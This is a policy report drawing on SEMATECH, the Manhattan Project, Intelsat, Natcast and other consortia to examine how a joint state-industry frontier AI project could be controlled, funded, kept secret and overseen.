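# Lessons from state-industry research consortia for a joint frontier AI project

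## What a joint frontier AI project would be, and which past projects bear on it

A joint frontier AI project would be a single effort, with state involvement, that replaces or absorbs several companies' separate frontier AI programmes. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other firms now each train their own frontier models and compete for customers, staff and computing power. Most proposals to merge these labs are made in anticipation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

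Governments and firms have pooled research before, often through a state-industry research consortium, an organisation in which a government and several firms jointly fund, staff or direct research. A consortium is not always a joint project, because its members may share only one part of their work, such as testing new factory equipment, and keep competing on everything else. A joint project requires much more of its members because it takes over the work they compete on.

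The case for merging the labs depends partly on oversight, which is the power of people outside a project's line of command to see what it does and to correct or stop it. A director who reads weekly reports from her own engineers is managing the project. A legislative committee that can demand those reports and cut off the money is overseeing it, while a committee that only receives briefings can see what the project does but cannot correct or stop it. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that decide whether staff report hazards and leaders act on them even when that causes delay, as when an engineer finds a fault a week before a launch. Oversight and safety culture depend on each other, since overseers can act only on hazards that somebody inside has been willing to write down.

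Supporters of a merger also hope to weaken race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to trade safety for speed because being first brings a large reward. Merging American labs could remove the pressure they put on each other, but it would not remove the pressure from China, which a national project might well increase.

### Four forms, from most state control to least

In a government-run project with firms as contractors, officials set the goal, hold the budget and own the product, while companies supply staff, factories or computing under contract. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked this way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a version in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. One legal route she describes is the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to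 accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If officials used the second power to reserve enough computing for the project, no company could train a frontier model outside it, and the government would not have to nationalise any company. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

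In a company owned by several states, each government holds a share and votes, and professional managers run the business. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to operate communications satellites, is the usual model. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed an "Intelsat model" for AGI that would treat the technology as commercial infrastructure, whereas other plans treat it as a weapon or a science project. Much depends on how the votes are divided, because a leading country may want enough to get its way, and its partners will want enough to make joining worthwhile. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, though it is presented as a work in progress.

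In an industry-led consortium with public money, the firms choose the research, the government pays part of the cost, and a member that dislikes the direction can leave. SEMATECH, which American chip makers founded in 1987, is the standard example. Such consortia tend to keep to precompetitive research, meaning work on methods that rivals all need and that does not decide which of them wins customers. It is hard to say how much of frontier AI research is precompetitive. Methods for securing data centres or testing for dangerous abilities probably are, but methods for training better models plainly are not.

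The main alternative to a joint project, and the one to judge it against, is competing labs under common rules. Each firm keeps its own programme and answers to a regulator or to a body the firms set up among themselves. The United States had a loose version of this in late 2026, made up of a voluntary accord and a federal Super Intelligence Force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI firms had signed the accord with the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump announced the Force soon after, according to *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026).

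These forms can be hard to tell apart from outside. The Manhattan Project gathered its leading scientists at a remote site, but Levin and Maas (2020) pointed out in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that an AGI project would not have to. Computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics, so a government could spread the work over many places or secretly back private companies. Labs that appeared to be competing might then be part of something close to a state programme.

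### Who has proposed one, and why

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and all 12 of its members voted to approve the report. It specifically recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

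Neither step deals with safety or oversight, and neither would require any labs to merge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he granted that there were risks to confront, but mainly answered that he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. So the commission asked for the urgency and money of the Manhattan Project but left open whether the labs would keep racing each other within the new project. If they did, the plan would not count as a joint project in the sense used here, and it could leave race dynamics about as strong as before.

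Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, but as a forecast. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that once AGI was visibly close, the US government would be "at the helm", Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and democracies would form a coalition. He also predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). For security reasons, he thought a startup was not equipped to run the country's most important defence project and had no hope of holding off all-out espionage without government help. A spy would want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that private firms may be unable on their own to keep weights from a determined state. That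 argument supports state help with security, but it does not by itself support a merger, because a government could in principle guard several labs at once.

The other attraction of a joint project is speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that putting the country's computing resources under one organisation would by itself bring the growth in training scale forward by about a year. It calculated that, with national funding as well, a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations could happen by the end of 2027, for a smaller yearly share of GDP than NASA received during Apollo. An earlier Epoch report had considered a run of that size for the end of the decade.

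Levin and Maas describe problems as having a "surface area", meaning how readily they divide into parts that many teams can work on at once. More funding brings fast progress only when the surface area is large. In 1932, they suggest, the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the sub-problems were. Training larger models now divides up well, but the science of controlling them may divide up less well. If so, a merger would speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work unless its leaders deliberately held back training.

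Some of the people who have studied the idea most closely oppose it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, trace what they call a "US National Project" to Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They accept that such a project could put safeguards in place centrally and would have a better chance of keeping dangerous models from spreading. But they still rate the risks of losing control and of war as high, and they favour building the means for an international halt. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) found it very unclear whether centralising would be better overall, but tentatively guessed that it would not, because it would concentrate power.

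### What exists in late 2026

No government has publicly merged its country's frontier labs. The closest US effort is the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, robotic laboratories, federal scientific data and AI models for particular sciences. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

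Companies take part mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose launch the Department of Energy announced on 9 February 2026. The consortium finds partners for its members, publicises funding calls, executes agreements and hosts working groups on model development and validation, data standards, computing and robotics (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The research institute RTI International administers the consortium through TechWerx, an intermediary it operates for the department. By July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), the members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic bodies, and partners had committed more than $800 million.

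Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reported in October that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of that, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, with Anthropic and Google also contributing. The two chip makers therefore account for more than 60 per cent of the total. The consortium can't treat the figure as cash, because such credits normally buy the donor's own products. The wider Genesis Mission also receives public money. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, put federal commitments at over $5 billion across 278 projects in July. By October there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One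 Year In*, recounts that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to answer reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

This is pooling on a large scale, but it falls well short of a merged frontier project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contribute tools and credits while still training competing frontier models of their own. Letting government scientists use a model is a much smaller concession than handing over its weights or the methods behind it, and the executive order directs the department to write clear policies on trade secrets and on who owns the resulting inventions. The consortium's listed duties include no power to direct, delay or inspect a member's training run. The amounts are also small compared with spending on the projects the order invokes. Levin and Maas estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of GDP at their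 peak, or roughly $80 billion a year for the American economy of 2020. The partners' $2.4 billion would be 3 per cent of that even if it all arrived in a single year.

The mission also adds little oversight in the sense defined above. The order requires a yearly report to the President, through his own science adviser and budget director, on the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships. It gives outsiders no new power to stop anything. This may be reasonable for a programme that applies AI to fusion or materials research, but a project to build AGI would need much more oversight.

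### The historical cases

Since nobody has run a joint frontier AI project in public, the evidence has to come from other technologies. The main cases are below.

| Case | Dates | Aim | Who controlled it | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | Build an atomic bomb | US Army, with firms and universities as contractors | What does secrecy cost in safety and outside scrutiny? |
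| Atomic Energy Commission | 1947–1975 | Run the US nuclear weapons complex; later also promote and regulate nuclear power | Commissioners whom the President appointed | Can one body promote a technology and police it? |
| Apollo and the Space Shuttle | 1961–1972; 1972–2011 | Land people on the Moon; fly a reusable spacecraft | NASA, with firms as contractors | Does a single programme without domestic rivals put safety before schedule? |
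| Intelsat | 1964–2001, as an intergovernmental body | Run a global satellite network | Member states and their telecommunications bodies | Can states share ownership when one of them leads? |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 1979 to the present | Raise safety standards at US nuclear plants | The companies that run the plants | Can firms police one another? |
| SEMATECH | Founded 1987; federal money until 1996 | Revive US chip manufacturing | Member chip makers, with the Defense Department paying a share | What will rivals share, and who steers? |
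| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | Read the human DNA sequence | Public agencies and charities, led from the United States | Can open sharing survive a private competitor? |

This report uses seven cases in which governments and private organisations had to settle who would control a costly technology, and in which inquiries, archives or audits left a public record of how they did it. Not all of them are research programmes. Intelsat ran a satellite business and is included because several states owned it together. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations are included as examples of good and bad oversight. The report leaves out CERN's particle collider and the ITER fusion reactor because, although both are large and international, no group of rival companies had to give up its main product to build them.

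The seven cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The United States ran or led every one of them, and all lasted long enough to become famous, so consortia that collapsed early are mostly missing. They also differ enormously in size. By Levin and Maas's estimates, the Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, roughly one two-hundredth of the yearly figure they give for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo. Counting successes and failures across such a group would mean little. The cases can show how a particular arrangement produced a particular result, and the reader can then judge whether the same causes would operate in an AI project. The nuclear cases need the most care, and Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are misdirecting AI policy.

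The one direct precedent in AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative, was a disappointment. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on it, pursuing what Levin and Maas say people would now call AGI. DARPA misjudged how near that goal was. The failure is a warning about timing, but it provides little evidence about control, because the initiative never came close to a system that anyone would have needed to stop.

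## Who controls and pays for a consortium

A government that pays for research can usually end it by withholding the money, but it needs a separate power to change work in progress. Its industrial partners may be able to leave and carry on alone. The founders of past projects divided these powers in very different ways.

SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") is a good place to start because auditors and economists studied its finances closely. In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of chips, and US officials worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign parts. The consortium's fourteen founding members, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AT&T, wanted to improve how they made chips. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to support them.

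### How SEMATECH divided control

The government was expected to give $100 million a year for five years, and the members had to supply at least half of the annual budget of about $200 million. Each company paid dues of 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A firm with sales of $50 million would therefore have paid 2 per cent, and one with sales of $3 billion would have paid only 0.5 per cent.

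SEMATECH's minimum dues kept small companies out. For *Federal Research* (1992), GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium. Most said their companies were too small to afford the dues, and the ten firms had generally gained little from the research. T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club", according to MIT Technology Review. But the president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned the auditors of a free-rider problem if outsiders could get much the same benefits as the companies that paid.

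Executives from the member firms sat on the board, chose the chief executive and set general policy. A second board of members' technical executives set the research priorities. The 138 companies that supplied chip-making equipment and materials shared one vote on the main board. The Defense Department delegated its role to DARPA, whose programme manager attended board meetings without a vote.

Congress wanted industry to lead, so it limited the Defense Department's power to modify SEMATECH's research programme. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from a Washington think tank, adds that the money came as grants, whereas defence contracts normally tie the recipient to fixed milestones. The memorandum between DARPA and SEMATECH set no technical objectives and required only that the consortium write an annual operating plan in consultation with the secretary of defense and an advisory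 council.

DARPA had the most influence over SEMATECH before it made the first payment. In the spring of 1988 it told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the funding, according to a chronology in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011), adapted from an earlier history. It also doubted that the research plan was adequate, and in May it obtained a promise of a detailed operating plan and of at least 20 per cent of the budget for research outside SEMATECH. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, came out of retirement to run the consortium. After that DARPA relied mainly on persuasion. In 1992 it proposed replacing the dedicated grant with money for individual projects that it chose, while congressional committees recommended another $100 million for SEMATECH as before.

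Members also exercised control through the staff they lent. About 220 of the 400 technical staff were assignees, employees whom member firms lent to the consortium for fixed periods of 6 to 30 months. Many companies at first did not send their best engineers, and William Spencer, who succeeded Noyce in 1990, had to press their chief executives for particular people. Some assignees brought pet projects from their firms that had little to do with the consortium's strategy. CSIS reports that SEMATECH set up an investment council to stop managers from competing for control over which contracts were awarded.

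Congress could end the grant, and the board could drop or redirect any project. DARPA could delay funding but had no vote it could use to stop the work. Members could leave on two years' notice, and while they belonged they could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

### The change of direction in 1989

The founders planned to spend more than 80 per cent of the budget inside SEMATECH, mostly on building and using a factory to demonstrate advanced manufacturing. They had not agreed on what the factory was for. Gordon Moore, another co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The planners wanted two production lines, one using a memory design from IBM and the other a design from AT&T. They spent heavily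 on the lines but made little progress.

In 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate the suppliers might not survive, and the members could end up buying essential tools from a country whose chip makers were their main competitors. SEMATECH therefore moved money from manufacturing methods to contracts with toolmakers. By 1991 it was spending about 48 per cent of its budget on outside research and running its own factory at about 60 per cent of capacity.

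LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving the consortium, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that a consortium for developing advanced chip processes had turned into one that gave cash to equipment companies. DARPA was concerned that equipment development would displace longer-term research, but it could not block the shift toward equipment.

CSIS counts this flexibility among SEMATECH's strengths and argues that a contract with fixed targets would very likely have broken the consortium up. That is plausible, given how quickly the original plan went wrong. But by then the government was paying for a programme quite different from the one it had agreed to support. Benzmiller, who interviewed people involved on both sides, concluded that the government received no tangible return on its investment, because it had given up the power to set the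 direction and could not get its own research priorities adopted. These included more advanced lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. His test is strict, since a healthier domestic chip industry was itself a defence aim. Still, the programme was built around the members' needs, and the Defense Department had to hope that these matched its own.

SEMATECH's worst supplier investment was in GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns. SEMATECH put $75 million into the company, which closed anyway. Critics at the time blamed a fixation on saving American firms in a business that had become global. Another weakness may have been that SEMATECH's equipment contracts gave members the right to buy new tools before anyone else but didn't require them to buy any, so the board could pay for a machine without guaranteeing it a customer.

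GAO nevertheless judged in 1992 that SEMATECH had worked well overall, and drew eight lessons for Congress. Industry should lead a consortium and pay at least half its costs, and senior executives should follow the work themselves. Before receiving public money, a consortium should study the whole industry, including suppliers, and write a plan with realistic goals. It should improve dealings between manufacturers and suppliers, choose projects that are useful across the industry, and consider how to give smaller companies some access. Congress should not assume that better technology will bring more jobs, because SEMATECH's members were building factories abroad and forming alliances with foreign rivals. Congress should also settle how and when public funding will end, which nobody had done for SEMATECH.

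The auditors suggested several possible tests, such as whether American firms had caught up with Japanese ones on cost. In the end the members decided, announcing in 1994 that they would stop asking for grants. Federal funding ended in 1996 after a total of about $850 million. Moore remembered that the decision surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". The members may have given up less than it seemed, since Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit understanding in 1987 that a successful SEMATECH would lose its subsidy after ten years.

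The members kept paying, at a higher rate than before, and changed who could join. SEMATECH had turned away Japanese-owned applicants in 1988, and its restriction to American companies lasted about as long as the US government money. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, by the economists Flamm and Wang, it began working with foreign chip makers in 1995 and restructured itself as International SEMATECH in 1999.

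### What pooling did to members' own research

American chip makers had regained the lead by the early 1990s, but it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed, because the dollar had also fallen, the US government had reached a trade agreement with Japan, and the market had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow asked the narrower question of whether members spent more or less on research than they would have without the consortium.

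Irwin and Klenow considered two ways a consortium might affect its members' research spending. Companies tend to neglect research that would help their rivals as much as themselves. If a consortium commits all of them to paying for it, total spending should rise. Alternatively, members might have been duplicating each other's research, in which case sharing it would give them the same knowledge for less, and spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow thought only the first case justified a subsidy, since firms that save money by sharing have reason enough to do it without one.

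To tell the two apart, they collected the accounts of 71 American chip firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen original members. They compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, adjusting for each firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in that share. They took 1.4 points as typical and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, estimating that SEMATECH had cut members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the whole sample's research spending.

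Their model also gives an idea of how useful the shared research was. They write a member's effective research, meaning the knowledge its spending buys, as

RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS

RI is the member's spending on its own research, and RS is the total that all members pay into SEMATECH. The government's matching rate is λ, which is 1 if the government matches the members dollar for dollar. Finally, θ is how much a dollar of SEMATECH research is worth to that member compared with a dollar of its own.

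Suppose SEMATECH had fourteen identical members, each paying in 1 per cent of its sales, and the government matched their dues. If each dollar spent there replaced θ dollars of a member's own research, a member could cut that research by 28θ per cent of sales without losing any knowledge. Its total spending, dues included, would fall by 28θ − 1 per cent of sales. Setting that equal to the estimated 1.4 per cent gives a θ of about 0.09. A dollar spent at SEMATECH would thus have replaced only about nine cents of research at any one company, but about $1.20 across all fourteen. This estimate is rough, because real members differed in size and the largest paid less than 1 per cent, but it suggests that pooling could have narrowly paid for itself without public money.

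The estimate is disputed. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the adjustments missed, and the method cannot detect any effect on the industry as a whole. Irwin and Klenow also polled the members, but only five replied. Three reported no effect on their research budgets, and two said that SEMATECH had let them spend less. Kenneth Flamm later used a modified model and estimated that the difference between members and non-members was roughly zero.

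Flamm and Wang also disputed Irwin and Klenow's assumption that shared research replaces what a company would have done by itself, since it may instead make further work worthwhile. Two firms might each need the results of the same three preliminary studies before they can start on their own products. If neither can justify the full cost of the studies, neither begins, but if they split it, both may go ahead and total spending rises. The spending figures therefore cannot show what kind of research SEMATECH did, or whether the subsidy was good value.

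These estimates don't imply that the consortium slowed its members down, because members could spend whatever they saved on competing with each other. AI labs that pooled research under the same rules could spend their savings on larger training runs.

### Command and contract in the Manhattan Project

The government controlled the Manhattan Project, which had no board on which companies could outvote it. In September 1942 the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. He answered to a small Military Policy Committee led by Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, and above it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson and President Roosevelt. Groves approved sites and contractors, controlled security and chose between competing technical routes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, reported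 to him.

The contractors included Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, which ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington; and the University of California, which held the contract for Los Alamos. The government typically covered their costs and added a fixed fee, which for DuPont was one dollar. It owned the plants and everything they produced. The government was also the only customer for an atomic bomb, so the contractors had no product to compete over and little to gain by withholding information from one another.

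Roosevelt or Stimson could have stopped the Manhattan Project, and Groves could halt any part of it. Congress could in principle have refused to fund it, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Contractors and individual scientists could leave without stopping the work. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the plant and kept it running. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, and his colleagues continued working.

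This arrangement avoided a quarrel over purpose like the one that took up SEMATECH's first two years, but it also left very few people able to correct a mistake by the leaders. DARPA could at least complain publicly to Congress about SEMATECH, and auditors reported on the consortium every year.

### Votes and investment in Intelsat

Intelsat sold a service, so its founders had to agree on who would own the business as well as who would run it. Eleven countries signed the interim agreements in August 1964. Each government named a body to invest on its behalf, usually the national telephone authority. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Comsat put up 61 per cent of the capital, held the same share of the votes, and managed the system. It could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed the support of partners with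 another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

The European members accepted this because only the United States could then build and launch the satellites, but they insisted on renegotiating within a few years. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each country invested in proportion to its use of the satellites, and no board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the consent of all but three members, regardless of their shares. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s and roughly a fifth by the late 1990s.

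After 1973 no single government could stop Intelsat's work, and any member could withdraw. The United States stayed in but let its companies compete with Intelsat. Members had agreed to consult Intelsat before using a separate international satellite system that might do it significant economic harm, but Intelsat could respond only with recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest, and PanAmSat, a private American competitor, launched its first satellite in 1988. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

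The early bargain gives some hope that a leading country would share control, since the United States agreed to rules that would shrink its own votes. But the bargain covered a telephone and television service, and the United States still made most of the equipment at the time. It would find the same concession much harder over a technology that its leaders thought decisive in war.

### How the Commerce Department ended Natcast

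Natcast was formally more independent than SEMATECH, but lost that independence within months. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $11 billion for semiconductor research. Part of this was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the Commerce Department was to establish as a public-private consortium. The department decided to have a new nonprofit run the centre. It appointed a committee to select the trustees, and gave the trustees a guidebook with draft bylaws and a ready-made certificate of incorporation. The trustees founded the body that became Natcast in October 2023.

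Supporters wanted the centre to be independent of companies as well as politicians. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that chip firms might steer a public programme towards their own interests. It recommended that the centre use its first five years of public money to build its own facilities, and rely on companies' fees only later. The paper's model was Imec, a Belgian research centre that was funded entirely by government when it began in 1984 and received three-quarters of its budget from industry by 2024.

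On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the Commerce Department signed an agreement for Natcast to run the centre for ten years with up to $7.4 billion. The department had to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. Government contracts normally let officials terminate for convenience, but this one limited both the grounds and the procedures for termination. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast's chief executive on 25 August that the agreement was void from the start and that his department would not abide by it. He complained that the previous administration had tried to bind its successors.

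His legal argument was about how Natcast was created. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may set up a corporation to act for it only if a law specifically authorises it to do so. *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that Congress had given no such authority and that the trustees had served as the Commerce Department's proxies. Zhang (2025) notes in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* that the Justice Department had informally suggested to the Biden administration that the plan was lawful.

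A footnote to the opinion is more troubling for anyone designing a similar body. The lawyers wrote that if the Commerce Department kept significant control over Natcast, it might violate the same Act in another way, and if it did not, it might violate the constitutional limits on delegating public power. They left both questions open. A law naming the operator would resolve the first objection but not necessarily the second.

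Officials were able to hold Natcast back well before they cancelled its funding. One source told Zhang that the department's new leaders withheld the approvals Natcast needed for its research programme, its investment fund and three planned facilities. A former trustee thought the department's veto over all of Natcast's programmes was excessive, but people in both administrations had complained that the department had too little control. These sources were anonymous and had all served on Natcast's board or overseen it, so they had some reason to defend it.

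The losses from the break are more certain. Natcast had registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members by the time it laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) put the loss at $64.1 million in administrative costs and at least two years of planning. The Commerce Department now intends to run the centre itself. By May 2026 its officials had not engaged with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which have a role in the centre by law.

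Natcast's members could leave if they thought it was a waste of time, but they could not keep it running themselves, because virtually all its money came from one department. SEMATECH's members had founded their consortium themselves and paid half its costs, so they could continue without the grant. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many companies, having spent years on Natcast, would probably decline to join whatever replaced it. If one administration set up an AI project by contract, without a law naming the body in charge, the project could end the same way under the next administration.

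### When the product is the prize

SEMATECH worked on methods for making chips, and its by-laws forbade it to sell any chips. Its members used the methods themselves and competed with their own designs. SEMATECH's annual budget was only about a tenth of what the members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991, and that sample included fewer than half of all members.

A frontier AI lab cannot neatly separate method from product, because customers pay to use the model its researchers train. The founders of a joint project would therefore have to decide who could sell the model. The project might sell access itself and divide the profits among members in proportion to their investment, much as Intelsat did with satellite capacity. It might instead license the model to every member on equal terms and let them compete on the products they built with it. Or the government might own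 the model, as it owned the atomic bomb, but companies would want much more than a one-dollar fee for giving up that much future revenue.

Getting the right firms to join would also be hard. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the companies that left SEMATECH may have been those with a low θ, which gained little from the shared research. In AI the lab with the lowest θ is probably the leader, since its rivals have the least to teach it. A voluntary merger would then appeal least to the leader and most to the labs behind it, but the race would continue if the leader stayed out. State help with security or computing, or a large share of the votes, might persuade the leader to join. But the larger companies in SEMATECH reputedly had more say over its research, and a leading lab that joined on its own terms could end up running the project.

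A member's departure would also matter more in a joint AI project. When Micron left SEMATECH, it kept making memory chips and the consortium continued without it. A lab that left a joint AI project would take its staff and much of what they had learned, and it would be most tempted to leave when it believed it could reach AGI first. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which borrows from Intelsat, therefore proposes that member countries ban frontier training outside the project. Some such ban seems necessary to end race dynamics. But it would also remove the threat of leaving, which was the main way a dissatisfied SEMATECH member could put pressure on the managers, so someone outside the project would need the power to correct them.

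GAO's advice that industry should lead does not carry over easily to a frontier AI project. GAO was writing about consortia meant to make an industry more competitive. Chip makers knew where their own factories were weak, and they paid at least half the cost of any research they chose badly. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no seat on a board of member firms. A government observer like DARPA's could warn the board, but oversight also requires a vote or some power to intervene.

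Officials could not count on stopping a joint AI project by withdrawing government funding. SEMATECH continued after its last federal grant, which did no harm because nobody needed to stop research on chip-making tools. AI labs can raise very large sums from private investors, so a government that wanted to halt a training run would need legal authority to order the halt or physical control of the computers.

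The founders would also have to plan for the end of the project. When the Commerce Department abandoned Natcast, the parties had to deal with unspent money, leases and plans for buildings. An AI project that ended as abruptly would leave behind model weights. If the clause on who owned them lapsed with the rest of the agreement, the company that ran the data centre might keep them.

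## Secrecy and what it costs

Nobody can correct or stop a project without knowing what it is doing. But a government building something a rival would like to steal has good reasons to keep outsiders from knowing. The Manhattan Project is the best-documented attempt to keep such a secret. Its secrecy endangered workers and kept critics away from the President, yet Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb.

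### How the Manhattan Project divided its knowledge

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, limiting each worker's knowledge to what the task required. At Oak Ridge, most of the young women who kept control-panel needles within marked limits did not know that the machines were separating uranium. Scientists generally needed permission to discuss their work with scientists at another site. Voices of the Manhattan Project, a collection of interviews with veterans, includes one with a man whom recruiters approached at Princeton in 1943. He at first wanted nothing to do with the job because they would not describe it. Friends on classified work would not describe it either, but they suggested that he look through recent chemistry journals, where he found reports of the discovery of fission.

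Dividing the work this way limited what any one person could give away, which mattered in a project of this size. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts the workforce at about 125,000 at its peak in June 1944. Conditions were bad and many workers soon left, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

Groves made a partial exception for Los Alamos. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientific staff discuss the laboratory's work as a whole at a regular colloquium. Many of the physicists Oppenheimer was recruiting would not have come without that freedom. In return they accepted a fence, censored mail and limits on travel, which left them little chance to talk freely outside the laboratory. Edward Condon, a physicist and the associate director, still resigned after about six weeks, giving the security policy as his main reason.

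Open discussion also had a practical benefit, because one group's discovery could ruin another group's design. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor contained an impurity that would set off the chain reaction too early in the simple bomb they had planned, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. Oppenheimer had to reorganise much of the laboratory around implosion, a far harder method that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. He could not easily have done this with staff who knew only their own part of the problem.

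The junior staff did not have this freedom. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist in the theoretical division, took over a group of technically trained soldiers who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, and the group finished nine in the next three months, as Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* (1976). Feynman gave all the credit to the explanation, but secrecy was probably only part of what had slowed the group down. He had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the soldiers, and they had begun running two or three problems at once.

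### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

Oak Ridge's chemists had trouble measuring how much uranium-235, the explosive form, their samples contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the results were still wrong. The Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Emilio Segrè, a physicist there, insisted on going to Oak Ridge to see for himself. At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes, with no idea that it could explode.

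The Army had considered the danger. It knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much. But its officers did not know that water slows neutrons down and makes them much better at splitting uranium atoms. Feynman explained that in water, a reaction could start with perhaps a hundredth as much material. The reaction could have killed people nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not have destroyed the town.

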